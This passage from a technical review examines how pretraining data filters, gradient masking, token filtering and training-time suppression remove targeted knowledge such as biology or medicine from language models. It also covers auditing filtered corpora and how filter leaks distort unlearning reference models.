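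Training normally works by calculating a gradient, which indicates how to change each parameter to improve the model's prediction. In the Spanish experiment, selective gradient masking worked as follows:

1. Before training, the researchers reserved a small part of each layer for Spanish. It consisted of 1 of the 32 attention heads, which combine information from different words, and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units that process the result.
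2. When the model trained on a story labelled as Spanish, it used the whole network to make predictions. The researchers then set the gradient to zero in the rest of each layer, so within the layers only the reserved part learned from the story. The token embeddings (the numbers that represent each token) also learned from it, because the Spanish stories contain many tokens that the English ones lack.
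3. For a quarter of the English stories, they switched the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learned to manage without it.
4. The model trained in the ordinary way on all the remaining text, which included both unlabelled English and any Spanish that the imitation filter had missed.
5. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

By the fourth step, training on the labelled stories has made the reserved part of the network specialise in Spanish. The model therefore relies on that part for unlabelled Spanish too, and most of the change from that text happens there, even though nothing in the step forces it to. The researchers checked this by measuring gradients with all masking turned off. Spanish text changed the reserved parameters much more, relative to their size, than English text did. In the rest of the network, the difference between the two languages was small.

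The researchers also worked out how much Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, about 144 million tokens, the finished model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had trained on just 965,000 Spanish tokens:

leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

With plain filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from every missed token. With masking, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. It was lower in larger models across the tested range of 8 million to 64 million parameters.

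*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar advantage for a related method that adds a separate module for each sensitive subject. When the researchers removed the labels from half of the data, deleting the module left the model with much less of the target ability than plain filtering did.

Both results depend on which documents lack labels. The unlabelled Spanish stories were a random sample, so they closely resembled the labelled ones. The documents a real filter misses tend to share a form. If a developer labels English medical pages and misses the German ones, the reserved part will specialise in English medicine, and training on a German page might mostly change the rest of the network. Neither study tested this, and Roland and colleagues list non-random label errors as an open question.

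### Removing biology from Wikipedia

*Beyond Data Filtering* also reports an attempt to remove a subject, biology, using labels from a real classifier. The models had 254 million parameters and were trained on English Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7% of the text. The experiment compared masking with two filters: a weak one that removed only the articles labelled as biology, and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment.

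The table gives the results as a compute penalty. A penalty of 95% means an ordinary model would need only 5% of the full training computation to match the model trained on filtered data on that kind of text. Ideally, the penalty is high for biology and low for everything else.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
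| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The weak filter removed every article labelled as biology, but the model learned some biology from the rest of the encyclopedia. The strict filter also removed three neighbouring subjects. It was barely better at keeping biology out of the model, and the model lost much of its ability in those subjects. Masking removed the most biology and did less damage to the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. With masking, the model could still learn medicine from an article on medicine, while some of the biology in the article went into the reserved part.

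Masking leaves a model with less general knowledge than filtering does. The filtered models trained only on the remaining articles, for the same total amount of training, so they saw more text on general subjects than the ordinary model did. Part of the masked model's training went to biology that the researchers later deleted. With these settings, the masked model was also poor at biology before the deletion (a penalty of 85%), so a developer couldn't just keep the undeleted version for trusted users. A looser version of the method lowered that penalty to 30%, but the deletion then removed less biology.

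The study has other limits. The models are tiny by current standards, and biology probably made up a larger share of the corpus than hazardous knowledge would of an ordinary one. The researchers measured how well the models predict text, so the results don't show which questions a model could answer. They also warn that the high penalties for plain filtering may overstate how well it would work on frontier models, which could learn from very few missed examples.

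### Medical passages inside permitted documents

Some of the biology that survived in Wikipedia was in articles about other subjects. A document-level filter's recall doesn't cover such passages, because an article mostly about another subject may not count as a target document. One of Rathi and Radford's examples is a web page about growing vegetables without soil, which mentions that *E. coli* and salmonella cause foodborne illness.

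Suppose such a page has 2,000 tokens, 40 of them medical, and the corpus contains a million pages like it. Keeping them all leaves 40 million medical tokens in the training data, while removing them all also discards nearly 2 billion harmless tokens. GPT-2 learned some French from similarly short French passages in English documents.

Rathi and Radford avoid the choice by filtering individual tokens. Their classifier scores each token using the words on both sides, so it can mark a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" as medical. They then apply either loss masking or removal to the marked tokens. Loss masking leaves a token in the input as context for the words that follow, but the model isn't trained to predict it. Removal replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model can't use it as context either.

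Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters on corpora from which they had filtered between 3% and 50% of the tokens. They wanted the models to lose medical knowledge but keep biology, the neighbouring subject. Among models that were equally bad at medical text, those trained with token filtering were better at biology than those trained with document filtering.

They also compared the methods in models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, and expressed the effect as a slowdown:

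slowdown = (computation used to train the filtered model) / (computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well)

At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30-fold, and token removal caused one of more than 7,000-fold. These slowdowns correspond to compute penalties of about 97% and 99.99%.

The figure of 7,000 is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Rathi and Radford increased the amount of training text in proportion to model size, so their smallest model used about 1/870 as much computation as their largest ((1,800 / 61)² ≈ 870). An unfiltered model with 1/7,000 of the computation would be smaller than any they trained, so the estimate seems to extrapolate the curve beyond their data.

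Filtering also had an effect in other tests, though the gap between token and document filtering was smaller. On two sets of medical exam questions, filtered models scored around chance. When the models wrote their own answers to common health questions, a stronger language model judged answers from token-filtered models to be about a tenth as likely to be correct as those from the unfiltered model. One answer described bone cysts as bacteria. Document filtering had a milder effect on written answers.

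These experiments used English educational web pages, so they don't show whether a token classifier would recognise a German sentence in an English article. If it did, the developer could remove that sentence and keep the article, which would help with mixed-language pages that pass a language check.

### Wrong labels and lower thresholds

Rathi and Radford also measured how much classifier errors matter. Their best token classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. They made it worse by flipping a random share of its decisions in both directions, then trained new models on the resulting corpora. If a is the classifier's accuracy and r is the share of decisions flipped, then

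error rate = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

With a = 0.89, flipping 10% of decisions raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%.

A small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective when the rate was low, but made little difference when it was already high. This agrees with the Spanish experiment, where the first stories to survive had a large effect. Correcting the last few errors of a good filter may therefore help more than correcting the same number in a poor one.

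Random flips only roughly imitate a gap, however. They scatter errors through the corpus, so a medical passage may lose only some of its words. A filter that fails on German leaves the whole German passage intact, and the model can learn a complete explanation from it. A model could therefore learn more from the same number of missed tokens if they all came from one form of text.

A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold so that the filter removes more text. Even a poor classifier gives medical tokens higher scores on average than harmless ones, so a low enough threshold removes nearly all the medical tokens and most of the harmless ones. Rathi and Radford argue that a sufficiently large model can still learn harmless subjects from what remains. In their experiments, with models of up to 521 million parameters, aggressive filtering improved the trade-off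 between losing medicine and keeping other subjects as the models grew, but it also made every model worse at harmless subjects.

Lowering the threshold helps only if the classifier scores the missed text higher than harmless text of the same form. Otherwise, the developer has to train the classifier on that form.

Token classifiers have a practical advantage here because they can learn from rough labels. Rathi and Radford trained some of theirs on labels for whole documents or sentences, which are much easier to get than token labels, and the resulting filters were only slightly worse. In another test, a large token classifier trained on a small one's labels became more accurate than its teacher, while a large document classifier trained the same way did worse than its teacher. These tests used English text, but this ability would be most valuable for other languages and for code, where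 labels are scarcest.

### What the filtered models could still answer

O'Brien and colleagues tested larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters, on questions. The ordinary form of WMDP-Bio rewards guessing, so they made two stricter versions. For the first, they removed every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 multiple-choice questions. The second is a cloze test with 1,076 questions. For each question, the researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing it the other options, adjust for length, and count the most probable answer as the model's choice. The table gives the scores of the unfiltered model and the model with the strong filter.

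| Model | Multiple choice | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% |
| Chance | 25% | 25% |

On the multiple-choice test, the filtered model kept more than half of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance:

(35.37 − 25) / (42.97 − 25) = 10.37 / 17.97 ≈ 0.58

It kept none on the cloze test. The 10-point margin on the 868 multiple-choice questions is too large to be luck, so something in the training data or the test must explain it.

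Documents with target knowledge may have survived the filter. If so, they should have raised the cloze score too, unless the model learned so little from them that it could recognise a right answer only beside three wrong ones. The cloze result doesn't rule out a small contribution. With 1,076 questions, the margin of error is about 2.6 points either way, so the model's true score could be as high as 27%, which would give it roughly a sixth of the unfiltered model's advantage.

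The model may also have inferred some answers by rejecting options that made no sense given the ordinary biology left in its training data. This would help more when the options appear together, as the difference between the two tests suggests. Such inference would also be hard to prevent without removing biology that the developer wants to keep.

Third, the model may have exploited patterns in the questions. Removing questions that other models could guess from the options alone reduces this problem, but may leave patterns that link a question to the right option. Two other results from O'Brien and colleagues suggest this. They searched for a change to the filtered models' internal states that would make the models answer 32 held-out questions correctly, then applied it to the rest of the test. The change raised scores on the multiple-choice questions but not on the cloze test, and the researchers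 suspect that it taught the models general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. They also trained filtered models on deliberately false biology texts, which often improved the scores. False texts shouldn't teach correct facts, but they can make a model more familiar with the test's vocabulary.

Given this evidence, the margin is more likely to come mainly from inference and test patterns than from surviving text. The evidence can't separate the effect of inference from that of test patterns, because both help a model choose between visible options.

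Fine-tuning can also reveal knowledge that a model has but doesn't show, because a little further training on almost anything may bring it back. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia text unrelated to the target subject. This quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a trained model's processing of the subject, but the filtered models did no better than before. The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on the target material itself, over 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They therefore probably had little hidden knowledge to recover.

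### Whether larger models need fewer survivors

Larger models generally learn more from each example, so the same surviving documents might teach them more. *Beyond Data Filtering* supports this with research on data poisoning, in which someone plants malicious documents in a training corpus. The number of documents needed to change a model's behaviour stayed roughly constant as the models and their corpora grew. If surviving documents work the same way, a developer who trains a larger model on a larger corpus would need a filter with higher recall to get the same protection.

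Yet in experiments, filtering has had a greater effect on larger models. The slowdown Rathi and Radford measured increased with model size for both document and token filtering. Roland and colleagues tested a wider range of sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and found that larger filtered models fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size in virology, the subject they had removed.

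These findings are compatible, because the experiments compare each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size, and unfiltered models also improve as they get larger. Suppose a small unfiltered model answers 50% of medical questions correctly and a filtered one 30%, while a larger pair scores 80% and 40%. The gap has doubled from 20 to 40 points, but the larger filtered model still answers more questions correctly than the smaller one. Roland and colleagues found the same pattern. Their larger filtered models performed better on the removed subject than their smaller ones, and this absolute performance is what matters to a developer worried about misuse.

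The experiments also differ in how much target text survived. Roland and colleagues added a labelled set of virology texts to their corpus and left it out for the filtered models. Their scaling results therefore show the effect of removing a whole dataset and provide little evidence about missed documents. Rathi and Radford used a classifier that missed some medical text. Their largest model trained on about 30 times as much text as their smallest, so its training data probably also contained about 30 times as many missed medical tokens. The slowdown still increased with model size, which counts against the simplest version of the argument that larger models need fewer surviving examples, at least up to 1.8 billion parameters.

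Poisoned documents all teach the same behaviour, which also makes them unlike most documents that survive filtering. Surviving documents on medicine mostly teach different facts, so a model trained on a thousand of them may learn many facts, each of them badly. The comparison with poisoning is closer when many surviving documents repeat the same fact, as translations of a single missed document do.

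These results may not hold for frontier models. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in models able to learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. They also trained their models on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most from a fixed amount of computation, but developers often use more. O'Brien and colleagues used about 80, and at that ratio a filter with the same recall would leave four times as many target tokens for a model of the same size.

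### Suppressing the subject during training

A filter only withholds text, so it can't counteract what the model learns from the documents it missed. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested whether also training the model against the subject can. They ranked the documents in an educational web corpus by medical content and removed the top-ranked ones, which contained 20% of the tokens. They kept the most medical quarter of the removed text as negative examples. After every 50 steps of ordinary training on the filtered corpus, the model took one step of gradient ascent on the negative examples, which made it worse at predicting them.

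In the unlearning experiments described earlier, gradient ascent did serious general damage to finished models. Here, ordinary training continued between the ascent steps and could repair much of the harm. Keeping separate records of recent gradients for the ascent and ordinary training steps was also important. When Glarou and Jaggi used a single record for both, the suppression looked stronger at the end of training, but nearly all the extra effect disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning, and the models became far worse at biology.

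They measured resistance by fine-tuning each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many million tokens this took. RMU is the unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal states, which they applied to a filtered model after pretraining.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
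|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression raised the fine-tuning needed to about 20 times that for filtering alone. The harm to performance on other subjects was moderate. Compared with the unfiltered model, the loss on correct answers to biology questions rose by 0.59 with suppression and 0.44 with filtering alone. For medical questions, the increases were 4.09 and 1.27.

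Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of what the largest model was pretrained on. It also seems tiny beside the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted, but the two studies used different endpoints. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned their models on medical papers and tested them on other medical papers. The unfiltered model that these models had to match had trained on general educational pages, so some of the rapid improvement probably came from adapting to the style of the papers. In the Wikipedia experiment, the unfiltered model had trained on about 137 million tokens of the same kind of article used in the test. To match it, the weakly filtered model needed 85 million tokens of biology, the strictly filtered and gradient-masked models each needed 92 million, and a model unlearned with RMU needed only 13 million. These token counts are useful for comparing methods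 within a study but not across studies.

Glarou and Jaggi's results on medical questions were more modest. When they continued fine-tuning well past the point where the models had caught up on medical papers, the suppressed model stayed behind the one with document filtering, but its advantage over token filtering disappeared. They pretrained each model only once, so chance may account for some of the differences.

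Suppression could in principle offset some of what a model learns from surviving documents. It made the models worse at medical papers and exam questions that weren't among the negative examples, so its effect spreads within the subject. But Glarou and Jaggi chose the negative examples with the same classifier that did the filtering, so the negative examples also leave out any document the classifier misses. They didn't vary the classifier's recall, and they trained on English web pages. If suppression spreads between languages as unevenly as unlearning does, negative examples in English may do little to offset what a model learns from a German page the filter missed.

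## How to audit a filtered corpus, and what a leak does to a reference model

To find out how many target documents survived a filter, and in what forms, a developer has to audit the corpus. The studies described so far suggest four steps:

1. Draw random samples of the documents that passed, separately for each language and format, and check them for target knowledge.
2. Plant labelled translations, paraphrases and tables in the raw data, and count how many the filter removes.
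3. Search the filtered corpus for the closest matches to known target documents, and have a judge review them.
4. Test the trained model in several languages and answer formats.

The first three steps don't need a trained model, so the developer can still improve the filter before paying for pretraining.

### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose a reviewer checks n randomly chosen documents that passed the filter and finds no target knowledge in any of them. Some target documents may still have survived, because a small sample can easily miss rare ones. If a share p of the passed documents contains target knowledge, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

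(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The blocklist that O'Brien and colleagues built passed 91.58% of their pretraining documents, or about 375.5 million. If a reviewer had checked 10,000 of these and found nothing, the limit would have been

375.5 million × 3 / 10,000 ≈ 113,000 surviving documents

By the rough estimate given earlier, the blocklist removed about 3.9 million target documents, so at most 113,000 survivors would mean a recall of at least 97%. That would be good recall, but a model could still learn a great deal from 113,000 documents. To lower the limit to 1,000, the reviewer would need a clean sample of more than 1.1 million documents.

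The limit rises if the reviewer finds any target documents in the sample. With one, it is about 4.7/n, or 178,000 documents here, and with two it is about 6.3/n.

A random sample is especially uninformative about rare forms. The table below uses invented counts to divide the 375.5 million documents into three forms, and compares two ways of reviewing 10,000 of them. Each limit assumes the reviewer finds no target knowledge in that form.

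| Form | Passed documents | Random sample | Upper limit | Sample by form | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prose | 370 million | 9,853 | 113,000 | 4,000 | 277,500 |
| Code and tables | 4.5 million | 120 | 113,000 | 3,000 | 4,500 |
| Non-English text | 1 million | 27 | 113,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |

With a random sample, the limit is the same for every form, because a form with a tenth as many documents gets a tenth as many places in the sample, and the two effects cancel out. The reviewer therefore couldn't rule out that 113,000 of the 1 million non-English documents, more than one in nine, contain target knowledge. Reviewing 3,000 non-English documents lowers that limit to 1,000 documents.

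The improvement leaves fewer reviews for English prose, so the limit for that group more than doubles. The developer can review more documents or divide the English prose further. For instance, 10 million of the 370 million documents might contain exactly one term from the blocklist, one short of the number needed for removal. A clean sample of 4,000 from that group would put the limit on its survivors at 7,500. The other 360 million documents would need their own sample, and their limit would stay high. Sampling by form therefore works best when most of the risk is in small groups that the developer can identify in advance. Each limit also has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that all three in the table hold is about 86%.

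These calculations assume that the reviewer recognises every target document. A reviewer who recognises only 80% of them would raise the first limit from 113,000 to about 141,000. Errors matter more when the reviewer has the same weaknesses as the filter. If the same language model chose the blocklist terms and reviews the sample, it may miss an outdated name for a disease both times. Errors in language identification also put some documents in the wrong group.

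### Planting documents whose content is known

A sample of passed documents shows what the filter missed but not how well it handles a particular form, because target documents in that form may be too rare to appear in the sample. A developer can measure this by adding labelled test documents to the raw data, with the labels hidden from the filter. To test a cardiology filter, for example, they might translate 300 articles on heart disease into German and add those. The share that the filter removes is an estimate of its recall on German text. Further batches could use everyday English, romanised Hindi, tables or code.

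The planted documents should enter the pipeline as web pages, before text extraction and the language check. Giving them directly to the classifier would miss failures that can happen earlier, such as an extractor that drops table headings or a blocklist that never escalates the page. Running the test on a copy of part of the corpus is safer, because these are real target documents and any that get through the filter would otherwise stay in the training data. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which describes a set of pretraining experiments, gives an example of such care. For one experiment, the researchers removed every exact copy of 1,000 memorised passages from the training data, then scanned the data inserted by their other experiments to make sure none of the passages came back.

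By the same sampling limit, a filter that removes all 300 planted German articles probably has a recall of at least 99% (1 − 3/300) on such articles. The 300 should come from different originals, because the filter will tend to catch or miss all versions of an article together, so ten versions of one article provide much less information than ten separate articles.

Recall alone doesn't give the number of surviving documents, but a developer can combine it with a count of the target documents that the filter actually removed:

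surviving documents = (target documents removed) × (1 − recall) / recall

In the invented example at the start, the filter removed 60 non-English target documents and had a recall of 0.10 on them, so 540 survived. A developer who didn't know these totals could plant 300 non-English target documents, see the filter remove 30, and count the 60 original target documents among those removed. The estimated recall would be 10%, which again gives 540 survivors. This estimate is rough, because removing 30 of 300 is consistent with a true recall of about 7% to 14%, or about 370 to 800 survivors. But even the top of that range is low enough to show that the filter isn't working on non-English text.

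The main weakness of planting is that it tests only forms somebody thought of. It can also overestimate recall if the planted documents are easier to recognise than natural ones, as machine-made paraphrases and translations may be. Human translations are better test material. Skow and colleagues used 100 news documents that people had translated into English, Hindi, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Swahili, Bengali and Vietnamese. A developer would need something similar for the target subject, along with some pages people originally wrote in each language.

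### Searching for neighbours of known documents

When target documents are rare, a reviewer who samples at random spends nearly all their time on irrelevant ones. An embedding search directs the reviewer to the most likely candidates. The developer uses known target documents as queries, finds the closest passages in the filtered corpus with a multilingual embedding model, and has a language model or a person judge each match. The search can match an English article on heart attacks to a German leaflet that shares no terms with it.

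The number of matches the judge reviews for each query makes a large difference. When Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data, the closest match was a semantic duplicate for only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems, but 75.9% had at least one duplicate among the closest 100 matches in each dataset. Reviewing only the closest match would therefore have missed most of the problems with duplicates. The judge accepted between 60% and 85% of the pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 and almost none at the lower end of the range they sampled.

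The search takes a lot of compute but is feasible for a large developer. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded 260 gigabytes of text, including 1% of the pretraining data, in about two days on eight H100 processors. Embedding all the pretraining data would take at most 100 times as long, or about 38,000 processor hours.

A search finds documents that resemble its queries, so it may miss a fact that no query mentions. An embedding model that works poorly in Hausa will rank Hausa pages too low for the judge to review them, and the judge makes mistakes too, as the hand-labelled pairs from the Olmo 3 search showed. A search that finds nothing also doesn't give an upper limit like 3/n, because the reviewed documents are not a random sample. The two methods work well together. If the search turns up an unexpected form, such as lecture slides in Portuguese, the developer can sample that form separately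 and plant more examples of it.

The audit should also cover the data used after pretraining. Spiesberger and colleagues found that one of Olmo 3's post-training datasets contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. The Olmo team had decontaminated their data and reported the model's score on this benchmark. They have since corrected the error.

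### Asking the trained model

Tests of the finished model reflect the effect of every surviving document, including those in forms nobody thought to look for. The developer should ask about the same facts in each major language of the corpus and accept answers in that language, because a model trained on text about a heart drug only in German may be unable to describe it in English. The developer can also try to draw out hidden knowledge by giving the model some worked examples first. O'Brien and colleagues used 16 question-answer pairs this way in one of their attacks on the filtered models.

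Answer formats need the same variety. The filtered models in that study did better than chance on multiple-choice questions but not on the cloze test, so either test alone would have been misleading. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (Khan, Laga and Sohel, 2026) shows how much the order of the options can matter. The researchers fine-tuned models on questions about images, some of which the models would later have to forget. For two of the three model types, the fine-tuned model scored 18 to 21 percentage points higher on those questions than a model that hadn't trained on them. Reordering the options cut that advantage to between 5 and 11 points, which suggests that much of the apparent knowledge was memory of a particular question in a particular layout.

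When the researchers trained models on several option orders, unlearning hid some answers without removing them. On one benchmark, the unlearned models got some questions wrong in the original order but got 25% of those right in every new order. The figure was 6% for a model that had never trained on the questions. The figures were close on the other benchmark (9% and 7%).

The program that marks the answers also needs checking. Khan and colleagues tried a lenient rule that accepts any answer containing the right letter. They left the options out of the prompt, as some evaluations do. An untrained model scored 87% against the right letters and 84% against wrong ones, so the rule hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Scoring some answers against a deliberately wrong key is an easy way to detect this problem.

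Comparing a model's answers across languages can also suggest whether it has seen the test questions. Abbas and colleagues recorded how often a model chose the same option in English, Arabic and French. Independent guesses would agree about 6% of the time (1/16). In their Qwen model, agreement rose from 9% to 80% after training on half of the test questions in Arabic. But Mistral's English score rose by 11 points with only a modest increase in agreement, so low agreement doesn't prove that a model hasn't seen the questions.

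Even a thorough test covers only the facts in its questions, and it can't show whether a right answer came from a surviving document or from inference. If a filtered model does well on some questions in Hindi, the developer can use those questions as queries for another search of the corpus. The model has already been pretrained by then, so it would be cheaper to run the same tests on a small trial model first, although a small model may not learn facts that a large one would.

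### How a leak flatters an unlearning method

A gap in the filter also affects researchers who use the filtered model as a reference. They measure how much knowledge an unlearned model retains with a score called residual access, R, which is 0 if the model matches the reference and 1 if unlearning changed nothing. If the reference learned some of the target knowledge from documents the filter missed, an unlearned model can score 0 and still have some of that knowledge.

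Suppose the trained model gives the right answer a probability of 0.80 and the unlearned model gives it 0.35. A clean reference gives it 0.10, which it can reach by guessing from the wording. Then

R = (0.35 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.25 / 0.70 ≈ 0.36

Now suppose that translations and paraphrases survived the filter and raised the reference to 0.30:

R = (0.35 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.10

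The unlearned model is the same in both cases, but it now seems to have kept 10% of its access instead of 36%. The error always goes in this direction as long as unlearning lowered the probability at all. The formula can also be written as

R = 1 − (p_trained − p_unlearned) / (p_trained − p_reference)

A leak raises p_reference, which makes the denominator smaller, the fraction larger and R lower. With a reference at 0.35, unlearning would look perfect.

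A leak can also change which of two methods seems better. Suppose method A lowers the probability to 0.12 and method B lowers it only to 0.28.

| | Clean reference (0.10) | Leaky reference (0.30) |
|---|---|---|
| R for method A | 0.03 | −0.36 |
| R for method B | 0.26 | −0.04 |

A is clearly better when compared with the clean reference. Compared with the leaky one, B is almost exactly at the target, while A seems to have damaged the model by making the answer less likely than it would be for a model that had never learned it. A researcher who wants the unlearned model to match this reference would choose B.

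Leaks also distort comparisons between languages. If a filter works well in English but poorly in Hindi, the reference model will be cleaner in English than in Hindi. Unlearning could then appear to carry over well to Hindi because the Hindi standard is too lenient.

Such a reference is still the right standard if the aim is only to remove the influence of particular documents. In *DUSK* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of unlearning, a model should keep any knowledge that the forget set shares with the retain set. But *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) points out that the forget set is often only a partial proxy for what people want the model to lose. If the aim is a model that doesn't know a subject, the leak makes the reference unsuitable.

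### Retrained models that could still recite deleted text

Experiments confirm that retraining a model from scratch doesn't guarantee a clean reference. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of four sizes on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded whether it reproduced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 documents. The researchers then deleted these 50-token passages from the corpus and trained new models on the rest.

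When the researchers deleted only exact copies, the new models could still complete up to 40% of the passages. They looked up a few of these at random and found near-duplicates in the training data every time. Many of the passages were standard text. One came from a genealogy website that uses the same paragraph for every surname, so the model could learn the paragraph from other surnames' pages.

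When the researchers used a stricter filter, which removed all text that shared any five consecutive tokens with the passages, the new models completed only about 1% of them, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. But the filter also removed about 31% of the tokens in the corpus.

The results show how much the choice of filter can affect an evaluation. Imagine an unlearning method that leaves the original model able to complete 40% of the passages. The original completes all of them, because that is how the researchers chose them. Compared with the reference that lacks only exact copies, the method looks perfect:

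R = (0.40 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0

Compared with the stricter reference, it has left more than a third of the access in place:

R = (0.40 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01) ≈ 0.39

The stricter reference isn't an ideal standard either, because stricter filtering often makes a reference less comparable to the original model. This one was trained on a corpus missing nearly a third of the original text, so it may differ from the original model in many ways unrelated to the passages.

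The 40% figure applies to passages that a model had memorised, which are more likely than most to have near-copies. It measures recitation of English text, not knowledge of facts, so it can't be used to predict how much a reference model would learn from translations. Liu and colleagues also found no case where a model completed a passage through more creative generalisation, which suggests that a thorough search for near-copies would have found most of the leak in their experiments.

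Khan and colleagues found a leak in a common way of splitting test data. The benchmark MMBench has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, because most questions appear several times with the options in different orders. When a researcher picks 1,000 rows at random and divides them into a forget set and a retain set, about half of the forget questions have a copy in the retain set. The reference model then trains on questions that should have been excluded from its training data.

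Even after the researchers removed the duplicates, their reference models answered 77% to 85% of the forget questions correctly. Khan and colleagues attribute this to inference from the retained data. General ability from earlier training probably explains much of it too, since the researchers fine-tuned existing models instead of training the references from scratch. The trained models scored only 14 to 21 points higher. With 100 forget questions, chance alone produces an error of 4 to 5 points in such a difference, and even a small leak could close much of the remaining gap. The researchers therefore continued only if the gap was at least 15 points, and they describe the reference as useful but not a gold standard.

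Neither study looked for translations of the deleted material, so it isn't known how much translations would add. Researchers can still allow for a possible leak by calculating R for a range of reference values. In the example above, if an audit suggests that a clean reference would score between 0.10 and 0.30, the result to report is that R lies between 0.10 and 0.36.

### When fine-tuning is the yardstick

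An unlearned model can match the reference's score and still differ from it internally. Khan and colleagues examined 170 unlearned models that still performed well on the retained data. Compared with the original model, 132 were closer to the reference in accuracy, but 159 were farther from it in their internal states. Researchers therefore often add a second test, fine-tuning a model on the target material to measure how much training it needs to regain the knowledge. A model whose knowledge was only suppressed should recover it quickly, while a clean reference has to learn the material from scratch.

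Suppose an unlearned model needs 10 million tokens to reach the trained model's level, and a clean reference model needs 100 million. The unlearned model then has 10% of the resistance of a model that never learned the material. If a leak reduced the reference's requirement to 40 million tokens, the figure would be 25%, and the unlearning method would look two and a half times as durable as it is.

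A leak can distort this test even when it doesn't show up in R. A reference whose only training text about a drug was in German might give the right English answer a probability of just 0.10, the same as a clean one. After a little fine-tuning in English, it could recover much faster than a clean model by drawing on what it learned from the German text. A low starting score in English therefore doesn't prove that a reference is suitable for this test. Fine-tuning the reference on unrelated text is a useful check, because a clean model has no target knowledge for that training to bring back.

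The direction of the error depends on how researchers report recovery. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) fine-tunes unlearned models on the invented authors in TOFU and plots how much each model's score rises from its starting point. The paper's method resists relearning better than three others, but less well than a retrained model. In this kind of plot, a reference model trained on leaked text could look more resistant than a clean one because it starts with a higher score and has less left to gain, which would make the unlearning methods look worse than they are. Reporting the starting scores and the number of tokens needed to reach a fixed level would make both errors easier to detect.

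If developers also use the same filtered model to judge how well filtering withstands fine-tuning, the documents the filter missed make filtering look weaker than it would be with a better filter. The same leak can therefore lead developers to underestimate filtering and overestimate unlearning.

### What invented facts solve and what they leave out

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by making up the facts. If they invent an author and write every text about her, nobody else has translated her biography into German, summarised it on a forum or put it in a table. The researchers know which documents contain the facts, so they can remove all of those documents and be sure that the reference model was not trained on the facts. They can also add a known number of translations or paraphrases, as some of the experiments described earlier did to measure what a model learns from text in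 another language.

The separation is still not complete, because a model may guess an invented fact from others like it. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that a considerable share of the usual TOFU reference model's answers contain the target knowledge, including some that are hard to guess. The paper suggests that the retained and forgotten authors are so similar that the model can infer details about the forgotten ones from the retained ones. A baseline is supposed to include such guesses, but they leave less room to measure an unlearning method's effect.

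Invented facts can also end up in later models' pretraining data, because benchmarks like TOFU are public and people may copy and discuss the questions online. Researchers who use a newer model should test it on the questions before teaching it the facts, or invent new facts.

Researchers also have to make sure that the model learned the facts in the first place. On one benchmark of fictitious people, Khan and colleagues' model answered only 18.9% of the forget questions after training, compared with 6.2% for the reference model. The team left that benchmark out of their main comparison because the gap was too small to rank unlearning methods.

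The larger drawback is a lack of realism. Most studies teach invented facts by fine-tuning on a small set of similar texts. A real medical fact appears in many sources and is connected with much else that the model has learned. Khan and colleagues note that knowledge from fine-tuning may be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. *BLUR* (2025) criticises unlearning benchmarks because the material to forget and the material to keep have so little in common. Methods that look effective on such benchmarks can fail when a single prompt combines a question about material to forget with one about material to keep.

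Most importantly for a filter, researchers choose how often an invented fact appears in each form, such as German translation. Their experiments can therefore show what 100 German documents teach a model, but not how many such documents a web corpus contains. The translated news documents that Skow and colleagues used are more natural than invented biographies, but the models' pretraining data may already include other accounts of the same events.

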